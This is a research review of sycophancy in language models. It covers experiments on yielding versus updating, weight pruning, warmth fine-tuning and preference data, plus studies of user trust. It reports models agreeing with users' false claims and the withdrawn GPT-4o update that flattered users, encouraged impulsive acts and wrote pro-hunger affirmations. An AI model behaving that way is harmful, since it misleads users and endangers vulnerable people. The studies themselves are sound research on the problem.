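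Training against pressure made Qwen3 yield more on all four question sets, by 4.5 to 17.4 points, and joint training gave a clean improvement on only one. Ma and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 was the hardest case because it yielded so little to begin with. The training method probably mattered too, since ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred replies lowered Qwen3's yielding on three of the four sets. Across all four models, fine-tuning reduced yielding in 13 combinations of model and question set, but it also worsened updating in nine of those.

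To explain the conflict, Ma and colleagues ranked each model's neurons by how much they contributed to yielding and to updating. Between 38% and 90% of the top 50 neurons for one behaviour were also in the top 50 for the other, compared with less than 0.03% expected by chance. They also compared the average directions in which pressure and evidence shifted the model's activations. The average cosine similarity between the two directions ranged from 0.40 to 0.84, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

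Some of this overlap may arise because both measurements compare a conversation that has a follow-up message with one that doesn't, so neurons that respond to any follow-up would appear on both lists. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, gives another reason to distrust the cosines. Lee found a similarity of 0.785 between two comparable directions, but withdrew the measurement after shuffling the labels gave values between 0.6 and 0.9.

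### Does the model defer to the user or to the claim?

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that a model revises its answers in response to whatever information is in the conversation, and that factual sycophancy occurs when it gives a user's unsupported claim too much weight. Many researchers instead describe sycophancy as a bid for the user's approval. The paper argues that this description puts too much emphasis on the user.

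Researchers tested two OpenAI models (GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra) and two Anthropic models (Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5) on multiple-choice questions that the models could answer correctly. They added a sentence to each question endorsing a plausible wrong option, and varied the source of the endorsement. Professors, textbooks and groups of independent sources influenced the models far more than the user did, while an unnamed acquaintance of the user influenced them less. Models also followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better record of accuracy. When the user and a more trustworthy source endorsed different wrong options, models that changed their answer usually chose the source's option.

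The next experiment varied the audience. Shapira and colleagues told the models in the prompt either that the user would see their answer and might respond, or that only a private grader would see it. Agreement barely changed between the two conditions, though it should have weakened in the private one if the models were agreeing to win the user's approval. To check that the models had understood the instructions, the researchers also gave them a side task in which the best choice depended on who would receive the reply.

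This is good evidence against simple approval-seeking on factual questions. Ma and colleagues also found lower updating rates for user opinions. That supports the same conclusion, since a model that put pleasing the user first shouldn't take a note less seriously when the user adopts it as their own view.

This result doesn't rule out approval-seeking as a partial cause, however. Both audience conditions told the model that only factual correctness affected its score, which may have removed the motive to please before the comparison began. Something must also explain why the model deferred more to the user than to an equally uninformed acquaintance. Preference training could have rewarded agreement with users until it became a habit that persisted without the incentive, regardless of who was watching.

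### Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5

Shapira and colleagues then asked whether less sycophantic models are also harder to correct. On half of the questions, the model had first answered wrongly and the user or outside source endorsed the right answer. Opus 5 deferred less than Sonnet 5 to both users and trustworthy sources. It adopted the user's position 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Sonnet 5, and the position of a source described as trustworthy 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. Measuring only deference to users would make Opus 5 look much better than Sonnet 5.

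Opus 5 therefore passed up many corrections. But a prompt that cites a textbook for answer C gives the model no argument to check, and a model that has worked out its own answer may have some reason to discount the citation. The comparison shows that Opus 5 defers less to authority, but it could still respond well to a proof.

Differences between models could also reflect how strongly each one holds its first answer. To rule this out, Shapira and colleagues tried to reduce sycophancy within each model, using system prompts that mentioned only users and, in two open models, activation steering. These methods also made the models less responsive to trustworthy sources. The drops in deference to users and to sources correlated at 0.87 in the frontier models and 0.90 in the open ones. The drops could correlate this strongly without being equal, for example if a prompt consistently reduced deference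 to users twice as much as deference to textbooks.

### Removing a thousand weights

To test whether the two behaviours depend on the same weights, Shapira and colleagues disabled weights linked to sycophancy in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. For each model, they used 512 conversations in which it had given in to a user's unsupported claim. They estimated how much less likely the sycophantic reply would become if they set each weight *w* to zero. The estimate is −*w* · ∂ℓ/∂*w*, averaged over the conversations, where ℓ is the negative logarithm of the reply's probability. They left alone the weights that mattered most for neutral questions and general instructions, then set the 1,000 highest-scoring of the remaining weights to zero, about one in ten million of the model's weights.

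On new questions with the same kinds of user statements, Llama gave in 38% of the time, down from 57%. Zeroing 1,000 random weights of similar size had no effect. The models mostly kept their general ability, and they could still learn new category labels from examples in the prompt.

The pruning procedure used no examples of outside sources, but it weakened their influence too. When Llama had been wrong and a reliable source gave the right answer, the source's pull toward that answer, measured in log-odds, fell by 53%. The pull of a user's false claim fell by only 35%. Pruning therefore reduced Llama's useful learning proportionally more than its harmful deference. The balance was better in Qwen, where the pull of the reliable source fell by 25% and that of the false claim by 42%.

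Shapira and colleagues also repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources, with no user opinions. Between 30% and 39% of the resulting weights matched the original 1,000. The match was 70% to 85% when they repeated the original selection with fresh examples, and only about 1% when they selected weights for factual recall. So the weights for deferring to users and for learning from sources overlap substantially but not completely, and it might be possible to separate them.

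Users were harder to resist when they offered an argument, even an empty one, than when they simply objected. Qwen gave in on 38% of questions when the user simply objected, and on 72% when the user added something like "the wording rules out the other choices". Pruning reduced these rates to 15% and 46%. A model that has learned to ignore simple objections may therefore still give in to an empty argument.

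Pruning did not consistently affect overly positive feedback on users' work or excessive validation of their personal decisions. Approval-seeking might still explain these behaviors.

These findings matter to anyone who tries to make a contrarian model by suppressing agreement. If the method works by making the model less responsive to claims in general, the result will be closer to a stubborn model than a contrarian one. The test with users who are right from the start would distinguish the two.

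### Room to reconsider

The conflict may come partly from how researchers run their tests. In their behavioural experiments, Shapira and colleagues told models to return only an option letter, with no written reasoning. Lee studied what happens when models can write more. Four small open models answered multiple-choice questions, and a user challenged every answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"

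When its replies were limited to 96 tokens, Qwen3 4B abandoned 8% of its right answers and corrected 12% of its wrong ones. With a 1,024-token limit, it abandoned 14% and corrected 43%. On an easier set of science questions, the model corrected 21% of its wrong answers with the shorter limit and 50% with the longer one, and it abandoned 3.6% of its right answers with either limit.

Whether a challenge helps overall depends on how often the model was right to begin with. If *a* is its initial accuracy, *k* the share of right answers it abandons and *c* the share of wrong answers it corrects, the change in accuracy is

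Δ = (1 − *a*)*c* − *ak*.

With the longer limit, Qwen3 4B started at 66% accuracy on the harder questions. The formula gives 0.34 × 0.432 − 0.66 × 0.136, a gain of about 5.7 percentage points. A challenge raises accuracy whenever the starting accuracy *a* is below *c*/(*c* + *k*), which is 76% here. With the shorter limit, accuracy fell by 1.3 points, a change small enough to be noise.

None of these corrections counts as rational updating, because the user gave no evidence. The model found its own mistakes when prompted to recheck its answers. Lee's results therefore don't overturn those of Ma and colleagues, who supplied real evidence. But they do suggest that a single tendency to switch answers governs both caving and self-correction mainly when the model's replies are short. Lee trained a classifier on the model's internal signals to predict whether it would correct a wrong first answer.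 The classifier also helped predict when the model would abandon a right answer if replies were short, but with long replies it didn't improve on predictions made from the model's confidence alone.

Lee's models had at most 8 billion parameters, and the experiments used just one form of challenge. It is unclear how much the result would change for a frontier model or a user with a good argument.

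### Trying to get both

In principle, a researcher could steer a model away from yielding without touching its ability to update. Ma and colleagues tried this by removing the part of the yielding direction, *v*_y, that lies along the updating direction, *v*_u:

*v*_y⊥ = *v*_y − [(*v*_y · *v*_u) / (*v*_u · *v*_u)] *v*_u.

They removed the overlap from the updating direction in the same way. On TruthfulQA, they tried 36 combinations of model, target and steering location. They called a result selective if yielding didn't rise and both updating rates improved. Removing the overlap raised the number of selective results from five to ten overall, but the number for Llama 3.1 fell from two to one. Qwen3's only selective result left yielding unchanged and raised updating by 1.3 points, which is one extra correction on a test of about 120 questions.

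Lee turned the steering on only when a separate predictor classified the model's first answer as right. This raised Qwen3 4B's accuracy by at most 0.4 points. A perfect predictor would have raised it by 6.9 points, so the difficulty was largely in identifying when the first answer was right. Lee also cites a 2026 analysis by Matthew Buchan in which steering with a sycophancy direction suppressed agreement even with users who were right.

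Consistency training raises the same worry. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, train a model to respond as if the user had expressed no opinion. Each pair of prompts contains a plain question and a copy in which the user says they prefer a particular wrong answer. In one version of the method, the model answers the plain question, and fine-tuning makes that reply more likely for the copy. In the other, training minimises the average of

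‖*h*(copy) − *h*₀(plain)‖²,

where *h* stands for the model's activations over the closing words that both prompts share, and *h*₀ for the activations before training.

Both versions made Gemini 2.5 Flash and four smaller Google models less likely to choose the user's wrong answer, with little or no loss of general knowledge. But the users in both the training pairs and the sycophancy test always preferred a wrong answer, so the results can't show whether the models also learned to ignore users who are right.

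If the method worked exactly as intended, the imaginary 70% model would still get 70 of 100 questions right when a user stated the right answer at the outset. It would learn nothing from the user, but it wouldn't oppose them. A worse possibility is that the model learns to avoid whatever option the user names, since a model following this contrarian rule can do well in training and would also score well on the sycophancy test. Irpan and colleagues warn that their models might learn to ignore too much information. Adding users who prefer the right answer would remove the shortcut. Wei and colleagues did something similar by making users agree or disagree with claims at random.

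Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, whose resist-only model gave such unstable results, also trained models to resist and accept persuasion together. They had two small models discuss trivia questions, and at each turn they generated several alternative replies, so that every conversation branched like a tree. A reply *y* received the score

*s*(*y*) = correct(*y*) + Σ *s*(*y*′),

where correct(*y*) is 1 if its answer is right and 0 otherwise, and the sum covers the replies *y*′ that directly follow it. A simple "I disagree" could therefore score well if it led to right answers later. When two alternatives gave different answers, the one with the higher score became the preferred reply for training. Resisting was the right choice more often than accepting, so the researchers discarded some of those examples to balance the set.

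In one test, an adversary tried to persuade Llama 3.1 70B of false claims with logical arguments. The original model accepted them 61% of the time. The rate was 86% after training only to accept persuasion, 15% after training only to resist it, and 23% after balanced training. In another test, the original model's accuracy on trivia fell from 73% to 40% after a user asked whether it was sure. With balanced training, accuracy stayed at 73%.

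The most informative test had equal numbers of cases in which the model should keep its answer and cases in which it should change it. A model that always did one or the other would score 50%. Balanced training raised average accuracy across three models from 49% to 64%, which is better than either fixed rule but still far below an ideal model that changes its answer only when it should.

The balanced models seem to have relied more on plausibility than on evidence. They switched when they already gave the proposed answer a high probability and their own answer a low one, and the other speaker's apparent confidence did not drive the decision. This works well for trivia that a model half remembers. It would probably help less with a true answer that the model considers unlikely, because the model would have to weigh the evidence to accept it.

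## Does being helpful require being agreeable?

It depends on what "agreeable" means. People call an assistant agreeable when it has a warm tone, when it agrees with them, or when it does what they ask. A reply can have any of these qualities without the others. Suppose a user writes, "I'm quitting tomorrow with no savings and no new job, and I know it's the right call. Please write my resignation letter."

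| What the reply offers | Reply |
|---|---|
| Warmth only | "You sound worn out, and I'm so sorry. I think quitting now would be a mistake, though, so I'd rather not write the letter." |
| Agreement only | "Quitting is the right decision. Write the letter yourself." |
| Compliance only | "Quitting without savings is a mistake. The letter is below." |

Only the compliant reply gives the user a letter, and it also includes a warning. Helpfulness nearly always requires some compliance, because an assistant that won't do a reasonable task is of little use. It requires agreement only when the user is right. It is harder to say whether helpfulness requires warmth. Researchers have studied this question in models fine-tuned to be warm, cold or disagreeable and in models prompted to play characters, but not in contrarian models.

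### Training models to be warm

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) ran the most thorough test in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, the published version of the warm-and-cold study mentioned earlier. They took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT, containing 3,667 replies, and had GPT-4o rewrite every reply. In the prompt, printed in full in the preprint, they told GPT-4o to write messages that could have come from the user's "closest and most supportive friend", using empathy, reassurance and an informal style, and to leave the facts alone.

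The researchers fine-tuned Llama 8B, Mistral Small, Qwen 32B, Llama 70B and GPT-4o on the rewritten replies. To check that the models had become warmer, they used an older model, GPT-2, to measure whether each reply was more likely to follow words like "My friend said" than "The stranger said". Human raters also found the new replies warmer.

Each model answered four sets of questions before and after training. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and other disinformation, and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.43 points after adjusting for differences between models and tasks, a large change for models whose original error rates ranged from 4% to 35%. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, well above these averages.

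Ibrahim and colleagues repeated the test with an extra sentence or two in which the user expressed a feeling, an attitude toward the model, or a wrong belief about the answer.

| What the user added | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the model, or deference to it | 5.2 |
| Any emotion (happiness, sadness or anger) | 8.9 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
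| A wrong belief | 11.0 |
| A wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

These estimates come from several statistical models, so small differences between rows may not mean much. But the first row shows that the warm models made many more mistakes even when the user had stated no opinion. When the user stated a wrong belief, that gap grew by only about four points, so most of the extra mistakes can't come from agreeing with a stated view.

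Some of the errors may come from agreeing with a belief that the user only implied. When asked whether vegetarian foods in shops commonly contain hidden meat, the warm Llama 70B said it was glad the user had brought this up and that many of them sometimes do. The question hints at a worry, and the answer confirmed it. But trivia and medical questions rarely contain such hints, and errors rose on those too. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that warmth and honesty often conflict in the human conversations that models learn from, so training a model for one may weaken the other.

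Neither the shorter replies nor a general loss of ability explains the errors, and the warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. Putting the warmth instructions in a system prompt instead had smaller and less consistent effects, though they still reached 14 points for Qwen 32B and 12 for Llama 70B when users had wrong beliefs.

### What the cold models rule out

Any fine-tuning can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models (Qwen 32B, Llama 70B and GPT-4o) on cold versions of the same conversations. The rewriting prompt removed reassurance, encouragement and even the words "we" and "together".

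The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. Qwen 32B and GPT-4o performed about as well as before, and Llama 70B improved slightly. The cold models made fewer errors than the warm ones in every condition, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of conditions.

This result makes it unlikely that fine-tuning itself, or something about the chosen conversations, caused the warm models' errors. It also counts against the explanation that GPT-4o dropped or garbled facts while making the replies warmer. According to the preprint, the researchers produced the cold replies by removing the warmth from the warm ones, so any fact lost in the first rewrite would probably be missing from the cold training data too. Yet the cold models kept their accuracy.

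It is less clear that warmth alone was responsible. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that the two styles may differ in other ways. The cold style is probably also closer to how the original models wrote, so cold training probably had less to change. Rewriting the replies in a style that is unemotional but as unusual as the warm one, such as legal prose, would help test this. Warm and cold training also used identical settings only for the two open models, because cold training made GPT-4o unstable and required a lower learning rate.

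The experiment is good evidence that an assistant can lose its warmth and stay accurate, but it isn't evidence about contrarian models, because the cold replies were supposed to agree with users wherever the original replies did, just in fewer words. The tests also don't measure how the cold models treat users who are right, since every belief the researchers added was wrong.

### Agreeable and disagreeable characters

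Shah and colleagues gave 13 small models 275 personas through prompts, and in nine of the models the more agreeable personas went along with users more. Each model responded to 4,950 opinions on 33 topics, most of them ending with a request for agreement such as "don't you agree?", by saying whether it agreed, partly agreed, partly disagreed or disagreed. Of the four exceptions, Qwen 3 0.6B agreed with everything whatever its persona. In Gemma 3 1B, Yi 6B and GPT-OSS 20B, the more agreeable personas went along with users less, though this link was weak in Gemma and Yi.

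The link was consistent but small compared with the effect of having a persona at all. Shah and colleagues split each model's personas into a more agreeable half and a less agreeable half. In Llama 3.1 8B, which had the strongest correlation, the more agreeable half agreed with users 9% of the time and the less agreeable half 1%, compared with 36% for the plain assistant. In all nine models with a positive link, even the more agreeable half agreed less than the plain assistant did. In Gemma 3 1B, personas instead raised agreement, from 37% without one to an average of 59%.

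One likely reason is that characters come with opinions. The personas included a pharmaceutical executive who defends high drug prices and a therapist who works with victims of domestic abuse. The therapist may score as very agreeable and still object to a user's plan for revenge, one of the 33 topics. A point of view may therefore reduce a model's agreement with users more than niceness increases it. But the results don't show whether the models became more accurate. The paper's labels of "truthful" and "deceptive" zones go beyond its data, because views such as "grades should be abolished" are neither correct nor incorrect.

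BIG5-CHAT provides some evidence in favour of agreeableness. Li and colleagues gave their fine-tuned and DPO-trained versions of Llama 3 70B several reasoning tests. The social reasoning test asks about everyday situations, such as how someone is likely to feel or what they will do next.

| Test (average score) | Untrained | Fine-tuned, high agreeableness | Fine-tuned, low | DPO, high agreeableness | DPO, low |
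|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social reasoning | 46.6 | 50.5 | 46.6 | 44.8 | 39.0 |
| Mathematics | 59.8 | 65.0 | 58.7 | 59.3 | 61.4 |
| Common misconceptions | 58.6 | 54.4 | 51.6 | 59.6 | 50.6 |
| Commonsense reasoning | 53.7 | 79.1 | 76.9 | 49.9 | 56.6 |
| General knowledge and reasoning | 54.0 | 53.1 | 52.0 | 34.9 | 49.1 |

The agreeable model did better than the contrarian one on all five tests after fine-tuning, but DPO reversed the order on three of them, including general knowledge, where the contrarian model led by 14 points. Only the agreeable model's advantages on social reasoning and misconceptions seem to hold with both training methods.

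The misconceptions result looks inconsistent with that of Ibrahim and colleagues, whose warm models did worse than their cold ones on questions from the same benchmark. This is probably because the two teams chose different opposites of warmth. Ibrahim's cold replies were neutral rewrites of useful answers, while Li's disagreeable ones imitated the Facebook posts of disagreeable people, and some were openly hostile. Learning to be rude could plausibly hurt a model's answers in ways that learning to be brief doesn't. Anyone who builds a contrarian model from hostile text runs the same risk.

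### Do people reward agreement when they rate replies?

If raters consistently preferred agreement, that would suggest people find it helpful. Anthropic's 2023 study was the first to examine this carefully. Its researchers had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of replies on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs, then used those features to predict which reply people had chosen. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors. But no single feature changed the probability of a reply being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and people also rewarded truthfulness.

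A second experiment suggests that a bare correction may score badly partly because it explains nothing, and not only because it disagrees with the user. The experiment used messages in which a user stated one of 266 misconceptions, and compared sycophantic replies with corrections. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored the sycophantic reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction also explained why the user was wrong, it usually scored higher than the sycophantic reply, although the sycophantic reply still won 45% of the time for the hardest misconceptions. Crowdworkers also tended to prefer explained corrections to sycophantic replies, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The sycophantic replies had an advantage, since each was the best of 4,096 attempts.

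Optimizing for these preferences had mixed effects on sycophancy. Two kinds fell when the researchers used Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of up to 32 replies, but some kinds rose during reinforcement learning. The model was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, which fits Yang and colleagues' later finding that much of sycophancy comes from earlier training.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) asked whether raters reward agreement with users who are wrong or mainly with users who are right. They examined three datasets, including the one Anthropic had used. For each, they calculated the share of comparisons in which raters preferred the more agreeable reply, minus the share in which raters preferred the less agreeable one.

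| Dataset | Who chose | All claims | True factual claims | False moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | Crowdworkers imagining themselves as the user | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public website that compares models | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

The most common result in all three datasets was a tie. Much of the preference for agreement came from cases where the user was right, when a helpful assistant should agree. Chatbot Arena is a worrying exception, because its voters often had a personal stake in the conversation and their preference for validation was especially strong when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter.

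*Via Negativa* makes a more pessimistic argument.

*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that no amount of preference data can remove sycophancy, because a choice between two replies always discards much of what the rater thinks but keeps the link between agreement and apparent quality. The Community Alignment figures count against such a strong claim, because different raters and instructions almost eliminated the tendency to favor agreement. However, Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train models on the three datasets, and they note that a model could learn a general habit of agreeing even from data in which most users are right.

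### How "supportive" can come to mean "agrees with the user"

Some developers have a language model, instead of a person, judge replies against written criteria. Without mentioning sycophancy, Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write criteria for 20 desirable qualities, including supportiveness and empathy. The criteria for supportiveness rewarded replies that "validate their views" and penalised those that "challenge the user's position". The criteria for social harmony favoured replies that avoided contentious corrections, even when the user had the facts wrong.

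The researchers then trained copies of Llama 3.2 3B on these criteria. For each prompt, the model wrote several replies, and training made those that scored above the group's average more likely. The researchers trained other copies on criteria that rewarded the opposite of each quality. After 1,000 steps, copies trained toward the qualities agreed inappropriately with 39.9% of test messages, compared with 36.9% for copies trained toward the opposites and 37.9% with a neutral judge. Supportiveness produced the largest gap, at 6 percentage points.

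These effects are modest, and the researchers had picked qualities likely to produce them. Twenty qualities chosen at random had effects in both directions. Still, the experiment shows how a developer could ask for a supportive assistant and end up training one that is reluctant to correct people. Rewarding the opposite quality doesn't reliably fix this, since training against empathy was the only case that didn't bring inappropriate agreement below the neutral rate.

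### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released and quickly withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished the release on 25 April, changed the system prompt late on 27 April to limit the harm, and began restoring the previous version the next day. As well as flattering people, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

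*The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts a test in which someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and it wrote them. Complying with the request was as much a mistake as agreeing with the user, so being helpful has to include declining some requests.

OpenAI's explanation resembles the preference-data account. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable replies. The company believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI said in its first post on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

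Before release, automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead because the users had responded well. People's immediate approval was therefore a poor guide to whether the model was helping them.

### How users received GPT-5

OpenAI moved in the other direction with GPT-5, released in August 2025. Gizmodo's *The End of Bullshit AI* reports that sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% to less than 6% in OpenAI's tests, and quotes the company's description of the model as "less effusively agreeable". Many users were unhappy. *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025) describes how some mourned older models that had served as therapists and friends. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5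 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes whose writer credited GPT-4o with helping them through anxiety and depression, and praised its "warmth and understanding".

OpenAI announced GPT-4o's return little more than a day after retiring it. By 12 August, it was again available by default to all paying ChatGPT users, according to posts by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, collected by Willison (2025).

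The release changed many things at once, so the protests are not clear evidence that people want an agreeable assistant and resent a franker one. OpenAI removed the older models without a transition period, and people also complained about short answers and usage limits. The protesters may not have been typical users, and what they missed could have been GPT-4o's warmth, its agreement or just its familiarity.

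OpenAI next tried to separate the first two by giving GPT-5 a friendlier tone, with more phrases such as "good question" and "great start". The Decoder's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after user feedback* reports that internal tests found no increase in flattery. Tangermann took a less charitable view in *OpenAI Announces That It's Making GPT-5 More Sycophantic After User Backlash*. Both could be partly right. A model can sound friendlier without endorsing more false claims, but if it calls every question a good one, some of that praise is unearned.

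### Rapport and disclosure

The best argument for an agreeable assistant is that people have to talk to it before it can help them. Someone who gets a curt answer about a headache may not go on to mention that they have stopped taking their medication, and without that information an accurate answer can be bad advice. People may also stop using an assistant that keeps correcting them, so they no longer benefit from its corrections. The Reddit post shows that at least one person valued GPT-4o's warmth at a very difficult time. However, none of these studies measured whether warmth led people to disclose more, and people's ratings of an assistant that disagrees don't measure whether it helped them.

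Agreeable models seem to do worst when users disclose something about themselves. The warm models made the most extra errors when users said they were sad, and sad users are among the people a warm tone is supposed to help. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a related problem in 14 ordinary commercial and open models. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user just before a message raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. The users were synthetic, so the size of the effect in real conversations is uncertain, but an assistant with more information about a user may be less likely to correct them.

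The same models agreed inappropriately with 34% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement and 14% from those who seemed open to it. The people who most need correction may therefore be the least likely to get it. Continued use of an assistant does not rule out this problem, since people can keep returning to one that misleads them.

This is a strong case against agreeing with people who are wrong. The case against warmth is weaker because it applies mainly to how researchers have trained for it so far. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest, but did not test, rewarding warmth and accuracy together or training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists. Isley and colleagues' rewritten comments became more receptive and almost always kept their verdict, so a model can at least write this way when asked.

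## Do people trust an assistant that disagrees with them?

People usually say they trust an assistant that disagrees with them a little less than one that agrees with them or presents both sides. It is much less clear whether they ignore the disagreeing assistant's advice when it is right. The experiments with live chatbots all used ordinary models given written instructions, and only some of those instructions told the model to disagree consistently.

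The experiments also measured different things. People can trust an adviser without liking them or choosing to return. A driver might dislike a blunt mechanic and go elsewhere next time, but still believe the diagnosis. For the car, it matters most whether the driver pays for the repairs it needs and refuses the ones it doesn't. Researchers who study AI advice use the term "appropriate reliance" for accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice.

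High trust doesn't guarantee appropriate reliance. Suppose an assistant is right on 80 of 100 questions. One user follows its advice on exactly those 80. Another also follows it on 80 questions but picks them at random, and so accepts about 64 right answers and 16 wrong ones. Both users might give the assistant the same trust rating.

### Ratings of trust

In one of their two experiments, Naveed and Fain had 200 people discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day week should become standard, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, then rate their trust in its information and reasoning from 1 to 5. Trust averaged 3.73 for the version with an objective persona and 4.26 for the ordinary model, which had no persona. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 0.52 points (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.78). People were also less satisfied with the objective persona (3.76 against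 4.41). The widest gap, 0.78 points after adjustment, was in whether people felt the model had treated their viewpoint respectfully.

The objective persona was also the most accurate under pressure. In a separate test with no human participants, a simulated user repeatedly argued for wrong answers to questions about common misconceptions. The objective persona ended with 81.9% of its answers correct, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary model and 8.7% for the most sycophantic persona. All four versions scored between 53% and 55% on a general knowledge test without pressure, so the instructions changed how well the model resisted pressure but not its general knowledge.

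Participants had little chance to notice which persona was more reliable, because they never saw the accuracy test and the policy questions they discussed had no correct answer. The results therefore don't show that people prefer wrong answers, a point Naveed and Fain also make. They add that the objective persona was not a contrarian. In another test, it still validated users in half of its replies, compared with 78% for the ordinary model. This fairly mild difference from the ordinary model was enough to lower trust by half a point. Neither sycophantic persona scored significantly higher than the ordinary model on trust, satisfaction or respect.

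Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to a real contrarian in *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*. They asked 83 students whether economic growth helps protect the environment and had them discuss it for about five minutes with a chatbot built on GPT-3.5. The opposing version disagreed with whatever the student argued, the reinforcing version agreed, and both gave a reason. The balanced version offered one argument for the student's view and one against it.

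On a seven-point scale, average trust in the opposing chatbot was 4.56, significantly lower than the 5.17 for the reinforcing chatbot and the 5.49 for the balanced one. The difference between the reinforcing and balanced chatbots is too small to mean much in groups of fewer than 30.

Part of the trust scale measured whether the chatbot's advice seemed objective, so being one-sided could lower a chatbot's score. The reinforcing chatbot lost much less trust than the opposing one, although it was just as one-sided. People may notice bias mainly when it goes against them, which would fit Rathje and colleagues' finding that people saw disagreeable chatbots as biased.

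A contrarian must also change sides whenever the user does, which can make it seem inconsistent. Two of the 27 students with the opposing chatbot complained that its opinion had shifted, and one called it unreliable because of this. Song and colleagues attribute the shifts to the rule that it always oppose the user. But the student who called it unreliable said it had switched to her opinion when she questioned it, which sounds more like the chatbot failing to follow its contrarian prompt. Three other students found it pushy or rigid. A stubborn model would avoid complaints about shifting opinions but would probably get more about being pushy or rigid.

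The timing of the survey may have affected these ratings. Before filling it in, every student spent about ten minutes debating the same question with a researcher who played another discussion partner, argued against them and gradually moved toward agreement. The chatbot never conceded anything, so it may have looked worse by comparison.

### An assistant told that the user was wrong

The comparison assistant in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* was much less neutral than its label, "non-sycophantic", suggests. In the live experiment, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o. The non-sycophantic version was instructed to respond as someone who saw the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable" and believed the user had been in the wrong. It was also instructed to be polite, respectful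 and empathic, and not to suggest any action, such as apologising, unless the user asked about one.

The sycophantic prompt was the same except that it reversed the verdict. Neither assistant was supposed to weigh the case, and the researchers had deliberately chosen kinds of conflict in which either side might have a point. The non-sycophantic assistant was effectively a polite contrarian to users who defended their own conduct, but it would have agreed with users who admitted fault.

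The study appeared in *Science* in 2026. According to the 2025 preprint, people rated the sycophantic assistant 8% higher on performance trust (qualities such as capability and dependability) and 9% higher on moral trust (qualities such as integrity and truthfulness). They also rated its replies 9% higher in quality.

The experiment had no neutral assistant, so these figures can't show whether agreement raised trust or opposition lowered it. The other two experiments suggest that opposition lowered it, because in both, participants trusted a flattering or reinforcing chatbot no more than an ordinary or balanced one.

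People were also poor at noticing that the verdict was fixed. In their written comments, 7% of those with the sycophantic assistant and 8% of those with the non-sycophantic one described it as objective or unbiased.

### Disagreement or tone?

An assistant that disagrees may also be curt, and people may dislike the curtness more than the disagreement. Naveed and Fain told their objective persona to skip unnecessary praise, keep replies short and avoid softening corrections so much that they became unclear. They acknowledge they can't tell whether its lower ratings came from what it said or how it said it.

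Cheng and colleagues separated the two in another experiment. They showed each of 804 people one of four Reddit posts about a conflict, asked them to imagine they had written it, and gave them a prepared AI reply. The reply said the writer was either right or wrong, in either an impersonal style or that of a close friend. The table below uses their regression coefficients to compare each kind of reply with the impersonal one that said the writer was wrong.

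| Reply | Moral trust (points) | Likelihood of using the model again (points) |
|---|---|---|
| "You were wrong", impersonal | 0 | 0 |
| "You were wrong", friendly | +0.41 | +0.23 |
| "You were right", impersonal | +0.61 | +0.83 |
| "You were right", friendly | +0.39 | +0.49 |

Agreement raised moral trust by 0.61 points when the assistant's style was impersonal, but made almost no difference when it was friendly. People were still slightly more inclined to return to a friendly assistant that agreed with them than to one that disagreed, but that gap was 0.26 points, compared with 0.83 for the impersonal style.

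This is encouraging for anyone who wants an assistant to disagree without losing people's trust, but the evidence is fairly weak. The interactions between style and verdict barely reached statistical significance, and only for two of the six outcomes tested. People also take criticism of a stranger's behaviour more easily than criticism of their own.

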